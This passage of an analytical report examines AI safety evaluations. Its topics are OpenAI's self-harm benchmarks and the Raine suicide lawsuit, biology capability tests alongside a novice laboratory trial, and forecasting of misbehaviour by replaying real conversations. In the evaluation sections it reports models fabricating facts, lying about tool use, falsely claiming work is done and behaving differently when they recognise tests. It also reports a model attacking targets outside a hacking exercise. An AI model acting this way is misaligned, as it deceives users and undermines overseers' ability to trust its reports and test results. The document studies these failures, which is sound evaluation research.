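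OpenAI introduced the replacement, Production Benchmarks, with the agent in July 2025. The benchmarks' conversations resemble real use, involve several rounds of messages and cover multiple languages. OpenAI designed them to be harder so that scores would have room to improve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on both tests for four models, and the self-harm scores are below, in per cent. The standard score combines expressions of intent and requests for instructions, which the newer test scores separately.

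| Model | Standard test | Newer test: intent | Newer test: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| o4-mini | 100.0 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

The two models with perfect standard scores did worst on intent, and GPT-4o was also last on instructions by a wide margin. Four models are too few to show that the ranking reverses, especially since their standard scores differ by less than two points. But anyone choosing among these models by standard score would have had no reason to avoid GPT-4o.

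### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had confided in ChatGPT for months. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, reports that Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew, so the update played no part in his death.

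In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines cite the GPT-5 card, where GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single prompts but only 73.5 per cent on conversations with several rounds. They argue that OpenAI designed the model for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on isolated prompts, creating an illusion of safety. The gpt-oss card, which OpenAI published two days earlier, has the same two figures.

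The figures are correct but not directly comparable. The newer conversations are longer and OpenAI chose them to be more difficult, so the 26.5-point drop combines the effects of length and difficulty. The 100 per cent score also covers both self-harm categories, while the 73.5 per cent score covers only one. The complaint describes the scores as success in "identifying" self-harm, but they measure whether the answers were unsafe. To isolate the effect of length, testers would need to give the model the same requests at the start of a conversation and after many messages.

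OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement published on the day of the lawsuit, better supports the claim about length. It acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this over time, but did not say when or how large the effect was.

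The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that its systems never stopped a conversation. If so, OpenAI also had a relevant measurement while Adam was using the product, but no one intervened in response.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had significant risk factors for years before using it. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing", according to a Claims Journal report of the same title (2025). In late 2026, families were still arguing in a San Francisco court over whether the company can be held legally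 responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

One case cannot show how well a refusal score predicts harm across millions of conversations, whatever the court decides. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. We cannot calculate a rate from these cases or tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway. The reporters also found that in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company therefore could not have checked its test scores at that time against how often the model failed users in real conversations.

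### Test scores and production traffic

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, compares the new version with the one from 15 August. It reports both automated test scores in three areas, each based on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and estimates from production traffic. The third column below shows the percentage fall in the share of failing answers, calculated from the test scores. For self-harm, the share went from 23 to 9 per cent, a fall of 61 per cent.

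| Area | Test score, August to October | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted improvement in all three areas. They were close on its size for self-harm but overstated it in the other two. The close match for self-harm is hard to interpret because the production estimate also reflects additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model.

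The way OpenAI built the two newer tests may explain part of the overstatement. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two equally good models each fail in a different 10 per cent of conversations. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first would score 0 per cent and the second 100 per cent. The real selection was less extreme, but it would still tend to make the older model look worse than the newer one. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

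OpenAI also wrote the detailed guides to good and bad responses that it used to teach the model and to measure compliance in tests and production traffic. The agreement between the two measurements shows that the model followed the guides more closely in both tests and real conversations, but not that fewer people came to harm. If the guides recommend a response that does not help, both measurements could improve without any benefit to users.

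Clinicians provided a partial check by comparing the new model's answers with GPT-4o's. They found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers for self-harm, 39 per cent fewer for other mental health emergencies and 42 per cent fewer for emotional reliance, though they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of judgements. OpenAI had recruited these clinicians, but outside researchers also found improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said that GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

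OpenAI had meanwhile built a test of long conversations, choosing real-world scenarios in which failure was more likely. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in these conversations. The general self-harm test contains different cases, so its lower score of 91 per cent does not mean that long conversations are safer.

Small changes in these scores also call for caution. In the October addendum, the score for conversations about suicidal intent rises from 87.4 per cent for the August model to 93.3 for the October one. The next month, OpenAI's results for GPT-5.1 listed both older models with the same score, 89.3 per cent. The August model's score for emotional reliance was 50.7 per cent in one document and 68.8 in the other. Either the tests or the conditions had changed, or repeated runs vary considerably. Large gains, such as the one in emotional reliance,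 appear in both documents.

Later scores rose and then fell. OpenAI compared four of its fast "Instant" models when it released GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026. On the standard self-harm category of Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored 83.6 per cent, GPT-5.2 93.6, GPT-5.3 88.4 and GPT-5.5 87.8. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT users, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that users received more unsafe answers.

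Tests on stored conversations also cannot show whether a model's own replies would have led the conversation somewhere worse, because the earlier messages are fixed. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported additional "Dynamic Benchmarks", which use simulated users. These are closer to the situation OpenAI described in its August 2025 statement, though a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress.

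In May 2026, OpenAI reported tests of risks that become clear only gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training and "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant warning signs from one conversation to the next. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for threats to other people. Across separate conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 per cent respectively.

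These tests cover the weakness that the standard refusal test missed, but the results are less informative than those from October. OpenAI did not publish the starting scores, so an improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe answers. OpenAI also gave no estimate from production traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether responses improved as much in real conversations.

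## Biology question benchmarks and a laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI could compare its tests of sensitive conversations with real conversations, but no company can wait to find out whether its models help someone make a biological weapon. Companies rely instead on tests with questions about laboratory work. A high score on these tests is a warning because it suggests that the model could help an untrained person do dangerous work that used to require an expert.

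Such a test can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk if high-scoring models give novices little practical help, and companies may then refuse scientists' legitimate questions for no benefit. It understates the risk if a model scores poorly but helps in ways that the questions don't cover. In 2025, researchers checked for overstatement by having novices work in a laboratory with access to models that had outscored experts.

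### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the test, reports that virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, and expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions from their own specialities. All but one of the leading models did better than the experts.

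*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. This scoring magnifies differences in accuracy on individual statements. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 78 per cent of statements correctly would score a little over 22 per cent, and someone who judged 87 per cent correctly would score about 43 per cent. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues.

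The scores influenced companies' safety decisions. The Center for AI Safety reports that xAI added safeguards to its systems because of the VCT paper. Luca Righetti explains in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that companies had also used biology tests to help rule out danger while models still did worse than experts. That argument failed once models overtook experts on most of the tests. Results from Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

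*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. The VCT cannot measure uplift directly, because it tests the model without a user. A novice might fail to use the information the model provides, or might have done just as well with a search engine. Batalis (2026) similarly notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can spot errors planted in written protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

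### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

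The team randomly assigned participants to two groups, so any difference in success would be due to either the models or chance. The 76 people in the internet arm could use search engines, YouTube and scientific papers, but not AI. The 77 in the model arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The team chose these models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial directly tested how much a high-scoring model helps a novice.

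Participants had five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) represent the core work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which arm each participant was in.

The main outcome, which the team registered before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet arm (6.6 per cent) did so. If the models made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine successful people in the model arm about 76 per cent of the time (P = 0.759).

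The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates, in per cent.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Cell culture | 69 | 55 |
| Molecular cloning | 16 | 18 |
| Virus production | 18 | 12 |
| RNA measurement | 10 | 7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5 per cent without, which was a significant difference. People in the model arm also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. But the team made many comparisons, so one or two could have been significant by chance.

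After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 per cent probability that it is above 1.

The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model arm than of the other arm completed each step except the last step of cloning. The 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that the models helped people get further at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

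### What nine successes can show

Only nine participants succeeded, so different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the main result. If one more person in the model arm had succeeded and one fewer in the internet arm, the model arm would have had the higher success rate, at 6.5 per cent compared with 5.3 per cent.

The team had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without, far higher than it found. At the success rate in the internet arm, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

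The trial gives firmer evidence about how often novices succeeded. Four successes out of 77 imply a true rate between about 2 and 13 per cent, far below the 40 per cent the trial was planned around. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, though it only weakly supports the conclusion that the models gave no help.

Real conditions could be harder than those in the trial, where the laboratory came fully equipped and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. They could also be easier, because someone outside the trial could take longer than eight weeks or ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

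### Why the test and the trial disagreed

Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks reflect use by experts. Experts write the questions in technical language. An expert may also notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may do neither.

They also think that hands-on skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to convey in text. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model arm came to see the models as less useful, while people in the internet arm increasingly believed that models would have helped them.

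Novices may also have struggled to get the best answers from the models. Two in five people in the model arm never uploaded an image, although many VCT questions depend on images. But the trial's data give this explanation limited support, because neither using the models more nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' chats and notebooks, found that the models themselves were often wrong. It looked at a part of the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model arm as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials as well as right ones. Only 29 used both the right materials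 and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might still have failed the hands-on part with better advice.

If they are right, the VCT overestimated the models' usefulness partly because it did not cover a planning problem that novices had to solve. Lack of manual skill would then be a smaller obstacle than the trial first suggested. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, and that only expert judgement takes years. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, which the trial team had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Both articles come from SecureBio, which helped to create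 the VCT.

### Other trials

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a smaller laboratory trial with a more encouraging result for the models. In this pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. While preparing the study, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio, but its output repeatedly included instructions to press a red button that did not exist.

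Models help novices a great deal when the novices only have to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues gave people up to 13 hours for each of a range of computer-based biology tasks. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the gain if read as a ratio of scores.

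On the VCT, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while the experts scored 22.2 per cent. Only ten people took the written tests, though each answered many questions. In one longer virology exercise, the models made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start.

Novices using a model can beat experts on the VCT, so difficulty in using models cannot account for the whole gap between VCT scores and the results of the laboratory trial. Novices do lose some of the benefit, since models working alone often scored higher. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. A model's high VCT score therefore predicted that novices using it would answer such questions well, but it was a much poorer guide to whether they could do the laboratory work.

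### Forecasts made before the result

Experts had expected the models to help more in the laboratory than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the share of participants in each arm who would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median predictions, in per cent, were as follows.

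| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 | 27 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

A forecast that the models would make no difference would have been closer to the observed gap than any of these medians. The virologists overestimated the novices most, even those working without models, which suggests that knowing the work well did not help them judge how hard it is for a beginner.

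Learning the result lowered respondents' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of the model arm to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in a repeat in 2030.

### Newer models and repeated trials

Models have improved since the trial. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which resembles the VCT but focuses on pathogens that could be used as weapons. The models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, while experts scored 31 per cent. A company that treats any score above the experts' as a warning would therefore be warned about all 13, and that threshold would not help it decide which models need the strictest safeguards.

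Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and cope better with badly written requests. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift. Until someone runs one, the 2025 result could itself falsely reassure people who apply it to current models.

A single trial also cannot show whether the VCT correctly ranks models by how much they help. Participants could switch between models, so the trial produced one result for all the models together. To test the ranking, researchers would need separate results for models with different scores, much as medical researchers compare many trials to check a surrogate measure.

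In his post for METR, Righetti, a senior author of the trial, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies use for each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the work took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

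Trials of experts would be harder still, because it is more difficult to recruit experts and to define success in original research. Righetti also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

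## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before a model is released

The trial with novices took eight weeks of laboratory work and produced one comparison. Misbehaviour in ordinary conversations is much easier to count. A company that runs a chatbot can measure the rate after every release and check whether its tests predicted it. OpenAI has done this with deployment simulation, its method of replaying past conversations.

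### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's answer.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade each answer for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share that fails is the forecast. Freeze it, along with the grader's instructions.
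5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If the grader finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 simulated answers, the forecast is that 25 of every 100,000 real answers will contain it.

The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 1.3 million conversations. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other 9 were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

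The method simulates only one answer per conversation, although in real use a new model's earlier answers would change what the user writes next. Simulating several rounds did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. As with OpenAI's sycophancy scores, any error in how the grader defines misbehaviour affects both the forecast and the measured outcome.

### The direction of change

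Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which they call Challenging Prompts because the prompts had made earlier models misbehave. These benchmarks cover nine of the content categories, so three changes of model give 27 cases in which a misbehaviour became more or less common. To get the simulation's prediction, they compared the simulated rates of the old and new models. The table shows in how many cases each method correctly predicted the direction of change.

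| Cases | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold (13) | 12 | 7 |
| Rate changed less (14) | 8 | 9 |
| All (27) | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 only (9) | 7 | 7 |

The paper's headline figures, 92 and 54 per cent, come from the first row. Across the large changes in all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time. It had no advantage on small changes, which matter less and are harder to tell from noise.

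Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the paper counts a tie as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Challenging Prompts also predicted the wrong direction for violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the violent crime prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

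Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in 16 of 27 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. Its forecasts of the rates themselves were also poor. To turn the scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories. OpenAI did not design these prompts to estimate average rates, but it does use them in decisions about release.

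### The forecasts against last time's rates

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any level. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. However, the previous-rate baseline was hard to beat. The rates below are for six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

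| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common instead. It beat the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's.

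A forecast can correlate strongly with the outcome and still add little, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Suppose three categories had rates of 2, 20 and 200 in the previous model and 4, 10 and 400 in the new one. A forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of two for every category. Its correlation with the new rates, on a logarithmic scale, is still 0.94, because it correctly predicts that the first category is rare and the third is common.

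GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, a factor of almost 150. Of the 20 rates, 13 differed from GPT-5.2's by less than a factor of two. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline. Their median errors are also close, at factors of about 1.47 and 1.53 respectively.

A stricter test is whether the forecast changes from GPT-5.2's rates matched the actual changes. The correlation between the two is about 0.39 across the 20 categories, or about 0.73 without calculator hacking, though any error in GPT-5.2's rates affects both changes and pushes the correlation up a little. So the simulation did carry information that the old rates lacked, but the very bad forecast for calculator hacking obscured much of it.

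For the formal test, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures the grader found in N real answers. The penalty is smallest when p equals K/N. An error of a given factor adds 100 times as much to the penalty in a category that is 100 times as common, so a few categories dominated the result. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and gained most on lying about tools. Its gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out.

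The test then tries every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the 20 differences in penalty between the simulation and the baseline. About 66 per cent of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed differences did (p = 0.66). The data therefore did not support the team's prediction that the simulation would beat the baseline.

OpenAI stresses the categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which matter most for a decision. The simulation beat the baseline in 8 of these 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the baseline predicts no change and so must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the categories OpenAI stresses. A developer also cannot know in advance which categories these will be.

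The forecast, which is what a developer sees before release, differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories. In five of them, the rate moved in the forecast direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was a fall but the rate rose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Comparing one simulation with another would have removed the false reassurance about harassment, because the simulated rate fell only from 37.6 to 36.5.

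### Which forecasts were blind

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. The team analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, with the real rates available, and nine of the 13 large changes in the headline comparison come from those two releases. Retrospective work can still be sound, but a team that knows the real rates may make choices that happen to fit those rates.

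Even for GPT-5.4, the published results use forecasts made after release. The team publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The published results use the April forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous-rate baseline (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

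After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates too weak. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. With the mistakes, the simulation seemed to do better than the baseline, though not significantly (p = 0.20). With them corrected, it did slightly worse. The test depends so heavily on the most common categories that one wrong number could reverse the sign of the result.

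The correction also raised the p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not present the result as confirmation, because they corrected the estimates after they knew the answers. Both corrections made their method look worse, and they published all three stages.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

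To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that did not respond as they do in ChatGPT. The team then compared that result with GPT-5.4's answers in GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

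Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the simulated answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. They have since changed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but checking that requires forecasts and outcomes from a later release.

Older conversations could still cause errors because people's use of ChatGPT changes. Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week under a single model, and in the typical category this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in use were not the only cause. This variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations. It also means the "actual" rate depends on which weeks the team chose to measure.

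The simulation is also meant to find new kinds of misbehaviour. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. This is a single success, identified in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour that the simulation should have caught. That audit could rule out types more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming it detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

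### Whether models recognise the tests

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would get a misleadingly good score.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways, using GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or real use. Monitors also searched the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, for statements that the model was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people would grade or oversee it. The traditional tests included coding problems, a mathematics competition, and scenarios meant to tempt a model to cheat or scheme.

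| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judges it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector flagged 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because everything except the last answer in a simulated conversation is real.

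The detector's near-perfect record shows that a model can easily recognise traditional tests when asked to look for them. It often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The model taking the test has no such instruction, and it mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of cases. These figures also do not show how it would have behaved if it had not noticed the test. Recognising a test of honesty could invalidate the result, though recognising a mathematics exam probably does little harm. Monitors judged that awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but this is one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A direct test would give a model the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare its behaviour.

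Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute does not yet know whether this is the case.

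Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### Simulating agents

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it acts on files, websites and other systems. OpenAI cannot run an untested model on the real ones, because it might cause the damage being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

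The language model that imitated the tools had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To test how realistic the simulations were, the team gave another model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had it pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would be picked 50 per cent of the time. But the team had used this same comparison to improve the imitator over eight rounds, so the 49.5 per cent may overstate how realistic the simulations were. In OpenAI's later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 42 and 42.6 per cent.

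### Using public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT use, across 19 categories.

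The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, so that the result would not depend on some kinds of misbehaviour being more common than others. The average rank correlation with the real order was 0.57. WildChat therefore helps to show which model has more of a particular problem, but not reliably. In Williams and colleagues' related analysis of three models, forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time. The forecasts' average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations.

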